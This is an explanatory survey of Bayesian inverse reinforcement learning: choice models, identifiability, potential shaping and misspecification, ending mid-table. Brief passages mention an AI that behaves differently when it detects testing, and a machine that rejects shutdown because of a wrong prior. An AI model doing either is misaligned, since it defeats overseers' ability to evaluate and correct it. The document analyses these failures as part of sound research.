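# Inferring what an agent values when its reward is uncertain

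## How a machine can infer goals from behaviour and stay unsure

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function, and so what the agent wants, from a record of its behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores states or actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes this function and a machine searches by trial and error for behaviour that scores well. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, introduced the inverse problem to machine learning, although control engineers had studied a close relative, inverse optimal control, since the 1960s. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the set of all reward functions under which a given behaviour is the best one and offered three algorithms for choosing among them.

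Inferring goals from behaviour is useful because people often find a goal easier to act out than to write down. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car joining a crowded motorway. An engineer might award a point whenever the car matches the traffic's speed, then find that the rule also needs a term for the distance to the car behind, and more tuning. Recorded driving already reflects how ordinary drivers balance the two. Economists reason in the same way. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, mentions labour economists who watch workers choose between job offers, and health researchers who infer from treatment decisions how physicians weigh risk against benefit.

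Most large applications, including route planning in Google Maps, use a single best-fitting reward function. A Bayesian machine instead keeps a probability for every candidate.

### The decision problem

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step by step in a changing situation. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function R that scores each step. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its weight.

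The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state)

In the inverse problem, the machine usually knows everything here except R. It also has a list of states and actions from a demonstrator, known in the literature as the expert.

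That list rarely singles out one reward function. A function that gives zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a less trivial example, a world of four states in which the expert keeps returning to one of them, s1. From s1, the expert's preferred action leads to s1, s2 or s3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The reward could be at s1, but it could just as well be at s2 or s3, which the expert can reach from s1. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some ambiguity of this sort remains even with unlimited data. A short record adds further uncertainty.

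### Linking reward to choice

To learn anything from a person's actions, the machine needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the person's reward function relates to what they do. Perfect rationality is a poor model because if the machine assumes that people always take the best action, a single mistake reduces the probability of the true reward function to zero, and no later evidence can raise it.

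The standard assumption is that people are noisily rational. They take better actions more often, and the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum runs over all the actions b open to the person. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, whatever its value; when β is large, the person almost always picks the best action. Researchers also call this rule Boltzmann rationality or the softmax rule. The probabilities depend only on differences in value, so adding ten points to every action doesn't change them. Doubling all the rewards while halving β doesn't change them either, and Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concludes that one can infer from choices only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. Any statement about how rational someone is therefore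 depends on the unit of reward.

Kang gives two explanations for the exponential. In the first, which comes from econometrics, a private random shock raises or lowers the appeal of each option, and the person takes the option with the largest total. If the shocks follow a particular skewed distribution (the Gumbel), this produces exactly the softmax rule. In the second, the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. With matching units, the two explanations predict the same behaviour, so they can't be distinguished using any record of states and actions. Both also define an action's value slightly differently from the formula above, because they account for randomness in the agent's later choices, whereas Ramachandran and Amir assume the agent chooses optimally after the current step.

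Pitis takes a third route, starting from axioms. Suppose the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference in their values, not on which other actions are available. With three or more actions, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c. The function that converts value differences into probability ratios must therefore turn sums into products, and the only increasing functions that do so are exponentials. The weak point is the assumption that the other available actions don't affect the ratio. Pitis imagines a choice among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The exponential rule gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of about 91 per cent and the other response about 9 per cent, although most people would see only two options.

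Often the evidence is a comparison: a person looks at two things and says which is better. Applied to a pair, the softmax rule becomes the Bradley–Terry rule, after the statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(x) − r(y))))

Here r(x) is the reward of x. With β = 1, equal rewards give even odds, a gap of one point gives a probability of 0.73, and a gap of two gives 0.88. Developers of language models use this rule to train reward models, the neural networks that learn from people's comparisons to score a model's answers. The case for it is somewhat weaker than the case for the general rule because, as Pitis points out, the argument about menus doesn't apply when there are only two options, and other increasing functions of the gap would satisfy it too. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) observes that the usual methods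 also hold β fixed for all feedback. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets β differ from one question to the next. When β is zero, the answer reflects the person's default and doesn't show which option has the higher reward.

### Bayes' rule over reward functions

Ramachandran and Amir put these pieces together. The machine starts with a prior, P(R), which gives each candidate reward function a probability before any evidence. It then observes demonstrations D and applies Bayes' rule:

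P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior. The term P(D | R) is the probability of the observed actions if R were the person's reward function. It is a product of one factor per action, each given by the choice rule. The factors can be multiplied because Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person follows a fixed policy and is neither learning nor exploring. The prior can include knowledge about the task. For example, a prior that concentrates rewards near zero suits a task in which most states probably matter little, while one that favours extreme rewards suits a planning problem with a few goal states.

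For example, a driver can take a short road past a school or a long road that avoids it. Under hypothesis A, the driver cares only about time, and the short road is worth 2 and the long road 0. Under hypothesis B, the driver also cares about the school, and the short road is worth 0 and the long road 1. Each trip involves one decision, so discounting has no effect. In this example, β = 1 and the two hypotheses have even prior odds.

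| | Short road | Long road | Probability of taking the long road | Posterior after one long trip | Posterior after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: only time matters | 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| B: the school matters too | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

Under A, the driver takes the long road with probability exp(0) / (exp(2) + exp(0)), or 0.12. Under B, the probability is exp(1) / (exp(0) + exp(1)), or 0.73. After one long trip, the posterior probability of B is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12) = 0.86. Each further long trip multiplies the odds in favour of B by about 6.1, and each short trip cuts them to a little under a third, so after one trip on each road the probability of B is 0.65.

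How much the machine learns from one trip depends heavily on β. With β = 0.1, the driver's choices are close to random, and one long trip raises the probability of B only from 0.50 to 0.54. With β = 5, the same trip raises it above 0.9999. The result also depends on which options the machine counts. If it counts a nearly identical side street as a second short road, one long trip raises the probability of B to 0.90 instead of 0.86, though nothing about the driver has changed.

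The 2007 paper's formula for the posterior treats the denominator of the choice rule as part of a single constant, but that denominator differs between reward functions. Leaving it out in the driver example would give B a posterior probability of 0.73 after one long trip. Bajgar and colleagues write the denominator out, and the figures in the table include it.

### Approximating the posterior

With two hypotheses, P(D) is a sum simple enough to do by hand. A realistic problem has a continuum of reward functions, with at least one unknown number per state, so P(D) becomes an integral over all of them. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes that integral as typically intractable. Evaluating each candidate reward function also requires solving a planning problem, because the choice rule depends on the values of actions and not just the rewards.

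Sampling methods avoid the integral by comparing candidates in pairs. PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, starts at a random reward function and proposes a neighbouring one. It moves there with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two posterior densities, and P(D) cancels out of the ratio. After enough moves, the chain visits each region of reward functions roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. To reduce planning, the sampler stores the best policy for the current reward function and revises it only when a move makes it suboptimal. ValueWalk, the sampler in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reduces computation further by sampling action values instead of rewards. Computing rewards from action values takes one subtraction, while computing action values from rewards requires solving the whole decision problem.

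Variational methods fit a simpler distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it. The researcher picks a convenient family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and an optimiser adjusts the means and spreads until the fitted distribution is as close as possible to the posterior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. P(D) only adds a constant to this divergence, so the optimiser can ignore it. Variational methods run much faster than sampling and can handle larger problems. Bajgar and colleagues use them to learn two Atari games from raw pixels.

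A fitted distribution can be too narrow, which would make the machine overconfident about the reward. Bajgar and colleagues checked for this in 100 random grid worlds of 64 squares, where they knew the true reward because they had generated it. Each simulated expert supplied five demonstrations of five steps. A well-calibrated 90 per cent interval should contain a square's true reward about 90 per cent of the time. ValueWalk's intervals did so 89 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the new variational method, QVIRL, and 52 per cent for an earlier one, AVRIL. The simulated experts all followed the softmax rule, so the test measures how well each method approximates the posterior, not whether real people choose that way.

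### Why uncertainty alone brings no caution

A machine with a spread-out posterior over reward functions won't act cautiously if it simply maximises expected reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the highest expected value under a posterior is the best policy for a single reward function, the posterior's mean.

The proof takes a few lines. Fix a policy and a starting state. The policy and the transition probabilities determine how often the agent can expect to visit each state, with later visits discounted, and the reward function has no influence on these numbers. Call them w. The value of the policy is then w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …, a weighted sum of the rewards. Because the sum is linear in R, averaging it over the posterior gives the same result as inserting the average rewards:

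E[w · R] = w · E[R]

Every policy gets the same score by either calculation, so the same policy wins.

In the driver example, suppose the machine must now choose a road on the driver's behalf. Before it has seen any trips, the mean reward is 1.0 for the short road and 0.5 for the long one, so it takes the short road past the school. After one long trip, the means are 0.28 and 0.86, and it takes the long road. A machine that was certain of those two rewards would do the same. After one trip by each road, hypothesis B has probability 0.65, so the school probably matters. The machine still drives past it, because the short road's advantage under A is larger than the long road's advantage under B, which leaves the means at 0.70 for the short road and 0.65 for the long one.

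The spread of the posterior affects behaviour only if the set-up changes. One possible change is hedging, in which the machine judges an option by more than its average. Say that after one long trip a third road becomes available, worth 0.8 under A and 0.75 under B. A machine that maximises expected reward ignores it because its mean of 0.76 is below the long road's 0.86, but a machine that looks at the worst case takes it because the long road could be worth nothing. Risk measures such as value at risk fall between these two approaches. The gain may be small. In the grid worlds, Bajgar and colleagues compared planning for the mean reward with planning for the worst tenth of plausible rewards, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 the best one. With ValueWalk's posterior, the cautious plan raised the worst-tenth score from 59.9 to 62.1, a difference no larger than the standard errors.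 With QVIRL's posterior, it raised that score by less than a point, and the return under the true reward fell from 70.8 to 66.9.

The machine can also ask about the reward before it acts. The proof above covers only policies that the machine chooses before it learns more about the reward. If it asks first, it can choose the best policy for each possible answer, so its expected reward is never lower than if it had acted without asking. Before any trips, a truthful answer would let the machine earn 2 if A is true and 1 if B is true, or 1.5 on average. Acting at once would earn an expected 1.0, so the answer is worth 0.5. After one long trip it is worth 0.28, and after two, 0.05. A machine that was certain of the mean reward would always value asking at zero, so the two machines are no longer equivalent when they can ask. The off-switch game, a model of when a robot should let a person turn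 it off, relies on the same kind of gain.

A method needs a posterior of roughly the right width to choose well which demonstrations to request. Bajgar and colleagues used each method to choose the starting points for further expert demonstrations, up to 30 of them. QVIRL's choices did nearly as well as ValueWalk's. AVRIL, whose intervals were far too narrow, stopped improving after about ten demonstrations.

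### Wrong rewards and wrong models

Reward misspecification, one of two faults called misspecification, occurs when the proxy reward a machine has been given or has learned differs from the true reward in a way that changes which behaviour is best. For example, a delivery firm might score its self-driving vans on travel time alone, in a town where people also care about the school. The vans would take the short road every day, whatever the effect on the school. The fault lies in the scoring rule itself, since no one's wishes have been inferred. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes the general pattern, in which such agents are indifferent to whatever the designer forgot to include.

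Model misspecification means that the inference rests on a false assumption. Suppose the driver is new in town and hasn't discovered the short road. She cares only about time, so A is true, but she takes the long road because it is the one she knows. The softmax rule assumes that she knew the values of both roads when she chose, so the machine applies Bayes' rule correctly and still gives B a probability of 0.97 after two trips. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the rule describes failures to optimise, not learning, and so adds a separate assumption that the person's estimates approach the truth over time.

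The second fault can produce the first, since a machine that plans with the wrong posterior plans for the wrong reward. It is also harder for the machine to detect, because the posterior expresses uncertainty only among the candidates the machine already has, under the behavioural model it already has. Five long trips by the newcomer would raise the probability of B to 0.9999, and the machine would then calculate that asking her is worth only about 0.0002.

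## What can be proved about recovering goals from behaviour

Ng and Russell observed in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Mathematicians have since worked out which other reward functions fit the same behaviour. The ambiguity of the reward is the set of reward functions that no amount of a given kind of evidence could tell apart, so most of the proofs assume that the person's policy is known perfectly and work out what follows about the reward. Such a proof covers every algorithm, but it applies only to people who choose in the way the theorem assumes.

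The zero reward is easy to exclude if people are noisily rational, but other members of the set are harder to exclude. Under the softmax rule, someone with no preferences is equally likely to pick any action, so a person who favours one action must have a different reward function.

### Potential shaping

Potential shaping changes a reward function without changing which behaviour is best. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and add the following amount to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

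F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, a commuter walks from home to a park and then to the office, where she stays. Let γ = 0.9 and let the potentials of home, park and office be 0, 5 and 0. Walking into the park adds 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 to her reward, and walking on to the office adds 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5. The −5 comes one step later, so it counts as 0.9 × −5 = −4.5, and the two additions cancel. The total would also be zero if she stayed in the park forever, because each further step would add −0.5, and these additions have a discounted sum of −4.5.

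The same thing happens on any path, because each potential after the first enters the discounted sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. Only −Φ(starting state) is left, so every path from a given start gains or loses the same amount. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) builds on this result. Yet the two reward functions describe rather different people, one commuter who is indifferent to the park and another who loves arriving there and hates leaving.

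### What each behavioural model leaves open

The amount of ambiguity depends on the behavioural model. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, analyse the maximum causal entropy model, in which a person maximises reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable. The bonus has a weight λ, which they assume the observer knows. They prove that one can choose any value v(s) for each state, and that exactly one reward function then produces both those values and the observed policy π:

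R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v in the next state)

The person's behaviour fixes the first term and gives no information about v. In a world of 64 squares with four moves in each, the reward function consists of 256 numbers. The policy has three independent probabilities per square, 192 in all, which leaves 64 numbers free, one for each square. Changing v amounts to potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states.

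Setting v to zero everywhere leaves R = λ log π(a | s). Under this reward, the person wants at each moment only to do whatever she is likely to do, regardless of the future. This is a valid solution, but it is useless for predicting what she would do if her circumstances changed. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods tacitly assume a constant value function, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator is short-sighted.

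Under the noisily rational model, many reward functions also fit the same behaviour. The choice probabilities determine the value of each action minus the value of the best action in the same state. For any function v of the state, adding v(s) to this difference and subtracting the discounted expectation of v in the next state gives a reward function that fits.

If the agent is perfectly rational, many more rewards fit its behaviour, because the observer learns which actions are best but not by how much. A perfectly rational driver who always takes the long road might prefer it by one point or by a thousand. Skalse and Abate describe exactly which rewards remain possible. One can choose any value function, give each best action the reward it requires, and give every other action any smaller reward. The zero reward also fits unless the observer knows every action that ties for best, because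 under the zero reward all actions tie.

| Behavioural model | What a complete record reveals | What stays open in one environment |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | Which actions are best in each state | The value of each state, and how far each inferior action falls short |
| Noisily rational, β known | The value of each action relative to the best one in that state | One number per state |
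| Maximum causal entropy, λ known | The value of each action relative to the others in that state | One number per state |

If the observer doesn't know β or λ, it can't determine the scale of the rewards either. The table also assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate let it depend on the next state too, so more reward functions fit the same behaviour. Behaviour depends only on an action's average reward across its outcomes, so raising the reward for one outcome and lowering it for another has no effect if the average stays the same. Outcomes that never happen can have any reward.

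None of this ambiguity does harm as long as the machine acts in the environment where it observed the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in an environment identically exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling and this kind of redistribution among outcomes. The guarantee is weaker with a perfectly rational demonstrator, because the candidate reward functions agree on the best policies but may rank the others differently. That would matter if the machine can't carry out a best policy.

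### Why a new environment can change the answer

People usually want a reward function because they expect conditions to change; if conditions stayed the same, copying the behaviour would be enough. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax had varied so little that past data couldn't show what a lower one would do, so economists estimated what car buyers wanted and simulated their choices under other taxes. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel left most citizens better off, raised revenue and reduced emissions. A forecast like this can be wrong if the estimated preferences fit the old data but aren't the buyers' actual preferences.

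The commuter shows how it can fail. Suppose she can also walk directly from home to the office, and the direct walk is worth 1 while the park route is worth 0. A machine that watches her considers two candidates, one with these plain rewards and one that adds 4.5 for setting out on the park path and −5 for leaving the park. In both, the direct walk is worth 1 in total and the park route 0, so with β = 1 she takes the direct walk with probability 0.73 in both.

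Then the council reroutes the park path straight to the office. The path is still worth 0 under the plain candidate, but it is now worth 4.5 under the shaped candidate because the −5 no longer applies. A machine that had adopted the shaped candidate would take the path and lose a point of true reward.

This is consistent with the theorem that shaping is safe in every environment, because the machine attached the 4.5 to the action of taking the park path, when it belonged to the move from home to park. The theorem applies if the machine instead records a reward for each combination of state, action and next state. But the machine then needs a reward for reaching the office by the park path, which it has never seen anyone do, so any number would fit its observations. Skalse and Abate conclude that none of the standard behavioural models can guarantee that a learned reward will transfer to new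 environments.

### Watching the agent in several environments

Rerouting the path also makes it possible to tell the candidates apart. On the first morning afterwards, the commuter takes the direct walk with probability 0.73 under the plain candidate and 0.03 under the shaped one. If the two were equally likely beforehand, observing one direct walk raises the plain candidate's probability to 0.96.

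Cao and colleagues prove a general version for the maximum causal entropy model. Suppose an observer knows a person's policy in two environments that have the same states, actions and rewards but different transition probabilities or discount factors. If the environments differ enough, the two policies determine the reward function up to an added constant, which has no effect on behaviour. Each state-action pair supplies one equation, and the unknowns are the value of each state in each environment, so the world of 64 squares gives 256 equations in 128 unknowns. The condition is demanding because, if actions have nearly the same effects in both environments, the equations nearly repeat one another and a small error in the estimated policies can become a large error in the reward.

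One environment can be enough to recover a person's rewards if it has a deadline. As the deadline approaches, fewer future rewards can influence each choice, so the change in the person's behaviour over time helps to separate immediate rewards from later ones. Cao and colleagues prove that this works if the rewards stay the same over time, the observer knows the final payoff, and the person can reach the states in sufficiently varied ways. It fails if the person must alternate between two groups of states, because adding c to every reward in one group and subtracting c/γ from every reward in the other leaves the behaviour unchanged.

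Adding more people in the same environment helps less. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best. Kim and colleagues keep only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit. This set never grows as demonstrators join, and it must shrink when a newcomer explores enough new territory relative to their stated limit. A constant reward always remains in the set because no behaviour can fall short under it, so Kim and colleagues need extra criteria to choose among the remaining reward functions.

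Demonstrations are often hard to collect, so it helps to choose the environments well. A robotics laboratory can easily change the weight or friction of an object, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses from a fixed list of environments. It first cycles through the list until its estimate of the reward is reliable. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would be most informative about the parts of the reward it is least certain about.

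Their theorem gives an upper bound on the worst loss, across all the environments on the list, from acting on the learned reward. The bound falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of rounds, at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the list. In environments outside the list, some error may remain however many rounds are run. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator's level of randomness is known, but we usually don't know this much about a person.

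All these results also assume that the agent pursues the same reward in every environment and behaves as the behavioural model predicts. A language model that behaves differently when it notices it is being tested would undermine these assumptions.

### What ambiguity does to a posterior

More data from one environment makes a machine more certain only about the parts of the reward that affect behaviour there. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the squared error in the estimated reward shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. But their measure of error weights each possible change to the reward function by how strongly it affects behaviour. A change with no effect has zero weight, so the theorem does not limit the size of such errors. Villin and colleagues make the same point about their own setting, where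 no number of demonstrations from one environment can reveal such a change.

Bayes' rule shows what happens to the posterior. Divide the reward function into u, the part that behaviour in the environment determines, and w, the rest. The probability of the data D then depends on u alone, so it cancels when one compares different values of w:

P(w | u, D) = P(w | u)

Given u, the posterior for w is the same as the prior for w, however much data arrives. The data can change the machine's overall belief about w only by changing its belief about u, and only if the prior links the two.

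In the original layout, each of the commuter's choices is equally probable under the plain and the shaped candidate. If the two candidates start at even odds, they remain there after a thousand mornings. The machine can still act well, because both candidates favour the direct walk, and asking her which one is right would not raise its expected reward. After the rerouting, the average value of the park path is 2.25 and that of the direct walk is 1, so a machine that maximises expected reward takes the path. A truthful answer would now raise its expected reward by 0.5. The machine therefore had no incentive to ask before the change, even though it would need the answer afterwards.

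A different prior would give a different result. One that concentrates rewards near zero would favour the plain candidate just as strongly before the first morning as after the thousandth. A narrow posterior in a direction like this therefore doesn't show that the machine has learned anything. Even a generally sensible prior, such as a preference for simple explanations, may not supply what the data can't.

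### Inferring rationality and reward together

So far we have assumed that the machine knows how the person turns rewards into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that when the machine must infer this too, favouring simple explanations is not enough to recover the person's reward. The paper represents the person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a rule that maps any reward function to a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

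Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns that policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. They add a bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy the machine follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss that any policy could suffer under any reward function.

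Watching the person in more environments doesn't solve this problem. Treating the environment as part of the state turns everything the person does into one large policy, and the same proof applies to it. Listening to what the person says doesn't solve it either, because saying "I want to get to work on time" is another action, and for any reward, some planner would produce it.

Three compatible pairs are especially simple. Suppose the commuter sometimes takes the train instead, and often misses it because she misreads the timetable.

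- No preferences: the reward is zero everywhere and the planner always returns π. She misses trains because that is how she behaves.
- Perfectly rational: the reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. She misses trains because she wants to.
- Perfectly anti-rational: the reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. She hates everything she does, including catching the trains she catches.

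Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. Most people would prefer a fourth account, in which she wants to catch the train and makes a mistake.

To test whether simplicity favours that account, they measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Suppose the shortest program for the simplest compatible pair is a million bits long. A short addition to that program applies the planner to the reward to produce π, and another turns π into any one of the three degenerate pairs. If the two additions total a few hundred bits, the complexity of every degenerate pair is within a few hundred bits of the minimum.

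Real goals compress behaviour, as when "she wants to get to work" summarises thousands of separate movements, but the degenerate pairs can use the same compression. Their program can calculate what she does from her real goals, then output the result as a list of things she wants. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the length of the program, regardless of whether the true goals appear partway through the calculation.

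A similar argument applies to reversed goals. If we reverse the sign of the reward function in the sensible account of the commuter, and replace her planner with one that reverses the sign again before using it, the policy stays the same and the program is only slightly longer. Simplicity is therefore not a reliable way to tell what a person wants from the exact opposite.

### How much the theorem rules out

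Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity, but they only conjecture that the sensible pair is much further from it. They argue that a sensible account has to specify how large each bias is and which actions count as mistakes, and that the policy doesn't determine either. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account needs a figure for each. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. These points make the conjecture plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that no one has found a simple recipe for separating goals from mistakes, but this is weaker evidence, since a short recipe could still be hard to find.

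The result also depends on what counts as a small difference in length. Under a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit, a program ten bits longer is about a thousand times less probable, so the reversed reward could be much less probable than the true one, or much more. Which is shorter depends on the programming language, and a language can even be designed to make the sensible pair the shortest program of all. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps that build the degenerate pairs are short. That seems fair, because a language designed to favour the right answer would already contain the missing information.

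The theorem therefore shows that simplicity alone is not enough to infer what people want, but it leaves open inference from stronger assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. Observing behaviour cannot supply them. At a minimum, they must settle the sign of the reward and distinguish some mistakes from preferences. For example, we might assume that people do better than chance by their own standards, or that people who express regret have usually made a mistake. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

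The softmax rule already includes such an assumption. In the driver example, changing β from 1 to −1 and reversing the sign of both rewards leaves every choice probability unchanged. Researchers exclude the second version by requiring β to be positive, which assumes that people tend to choose what is better for them. With that planner fixed, and with observations from sufficiently different environments, the reward can be determined up to a constant. However, the rule allows only for random mistakes. A machine that uses it and assumes the commuter knows the train times will infer that she likes missing the train, much as it misjudged the driver who was new in town. Armstrong and Mindermann think weaker assumptions may be possible, such as a planner that starts out noisily rational and adapts to a person's systematic errors, and researchers have begun trying to learn such errors from data.

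## What happens to the inference when the model of the person is wrong

A Bayesian machine can become almost certain of a false reward function. If all its hypotheses are false, the posterior concentrates on the one that best predicts the person's behaviour.

Suppose the driver cares only about time but wrongly believes the short road is closed, so she takes the long road every day. The machine assumes that she is choosing between two open roads, with β = 1. As before, each long trip multiplies the odds for hypothesis B (the school matters too) over hypothesis A (only time matters) by about 6.1, so ten trips turn even odds into about 75 million to one. By then the machine estimates almost no value in asking her. A wrong prior can make a machine reject shutdown for much the same reason.

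Neither hypothesis describes her behaviour, since she takes the long road with probability 1. The posterior depends on how far each one is from the truth. Write D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence from her actual choice probabilities to those the hypothesis implies. After n trips, roughly,

odds of B to A = prior odds × exp(n × (D_A − D_B))

Here D_A is 2.13 and D_B is 0.31, and exp(2.13 − 0.31) gives the factor of about 6.1. The factor depends only on the difference between the two divergences, so the odds grow exponentially even if both are large.

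This can happen even when her behaviour is inconsistent. If she chose her road by coin toss every morning and took each one on 50 of 100 trips, the odds for B would reach about 40 trillion to one, even though her choices would be no evidence of what she wants. The machine converges on B if she takes the long road on more than about 40 per cent of trips, and on A if she takes it less often.

The machine can correct the error by considering more hypotheses, but not by observing more trips. Suppose it also considers that she cares only about time and thinks the short road is closed, and gives this a thousandth of B's prior probability. The new hypothesis predicts every long trip with certainty, so its probability relative to B's grows by a factor of 1.37 per trip, and the two are about equally likely after 22 trips. But a driver who cares about the school and thinks the road is closed would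 behave identically. A machine that gave these two closed-road hypotheses equal priors would end up with even odds on whether the school matters to her. Those odds are right, because we can't infer anything about her preferences from her taking the only road she thinks is open.

### Mistakes about the options a person had

The machine is wrong about which options the driver thought she had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) study this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In one of their examples, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging stands out, and doesn't notice a cheaper pack that contains more. A machine that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

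The machine can sometimes detect the error. If the person chooses something that isn't on the machine's list of options, its model gave that choice zero probability, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the machine fall back on a safe default. They classify the undetected errors by whether the person's list included the best option, and by whether the machine's list leaves out some of her options, adds others, or does both.

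They compared the classes in four simulated grid worlds of 400 squares, with lava on some squares and a goal in one corner. The true reward depended on lava, reaching the goal and the time taken. A simulated person gave the best demonstration on her list. The machine then computed one posterior using her real list and another using its mistaken one, and planned for the mean reward of each. Regret is the true reward the machine lost by using the mistaken list, so regret is negative when the mistake helped. Each class had 24 trials.

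| Was the best option on the person's list? | Error in the machine's list | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves options out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, because the mistaken posterior often led to an equally good plan. When the best option was on both lists, the mean regret was also close to zero. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is exactly zero if the person makes the same choice from either list and each pair of lists is as likely as the same pair with the roles swapped. Swapping the lists turns any loss into an equal gain, so losses and gains cancel on average, though single cases can still go badly. A machine that left options out tended to be overconfident, and one that added options tended to be underconfident.

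The errors were severe when the person had overlooked the best option and the machine's list both added options and left some out. Regret averaged 2.06, but a few trials dominate that mean, including one that reached 24.7, so its exact size means little. The mechanism is clear from one example, in which the person considered two poor routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. None of the alternatives on the machine's list was worse than her choice, and some were shorter with less lava. The machine concluded that she liked long routes and lava, when she disliked both.

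The same reversal happens with the driver, although cases like hers are usually milder. The machine's list contains the long road, the only option she considered, and adds the short one. Freedman and colleagues point out that when the machine only adds options, its list normally still contains something worse than the person's choice, which prevents a complete reversal. But this requires the person to have considered at least two options. The driver considered one, and by her own standards it is the worst on the machine's list. They suggest that designers err towards long lists of options, which may be sensible on average but wouldn't have helped here.

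Most of these lists were random samples, but in a fifth grid world Freedman and colleagues gave the person a more realistic bias. She took "goal" to mean the end of the journey, so she considered only routes that finished there. The machine's list of the routes she considered also included one that avoided the lava but didn't finish at the goal. Including that route produced a regret of 0.67, even though it left the machine less confident than the correct list would have.

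### Which errors a behavioural model tolerates

A behavioural model can be wrong about more than the person's options. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a behavioural model as a function from reward functions to policies. The machine assumes a model f, but the person follows g, and her true reward function is R. Given unlimited data, the machine finds a reward function R′ that explains her policy, so f(R′) = g(R). Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if every such R′ is equivalent to R.

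The definition's remaining conditions are that the models f and g differ, that f recovers an equivalent reward when it is correct, and that f can explain every policy that g produces. Two reward functions can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

| Model the machine assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
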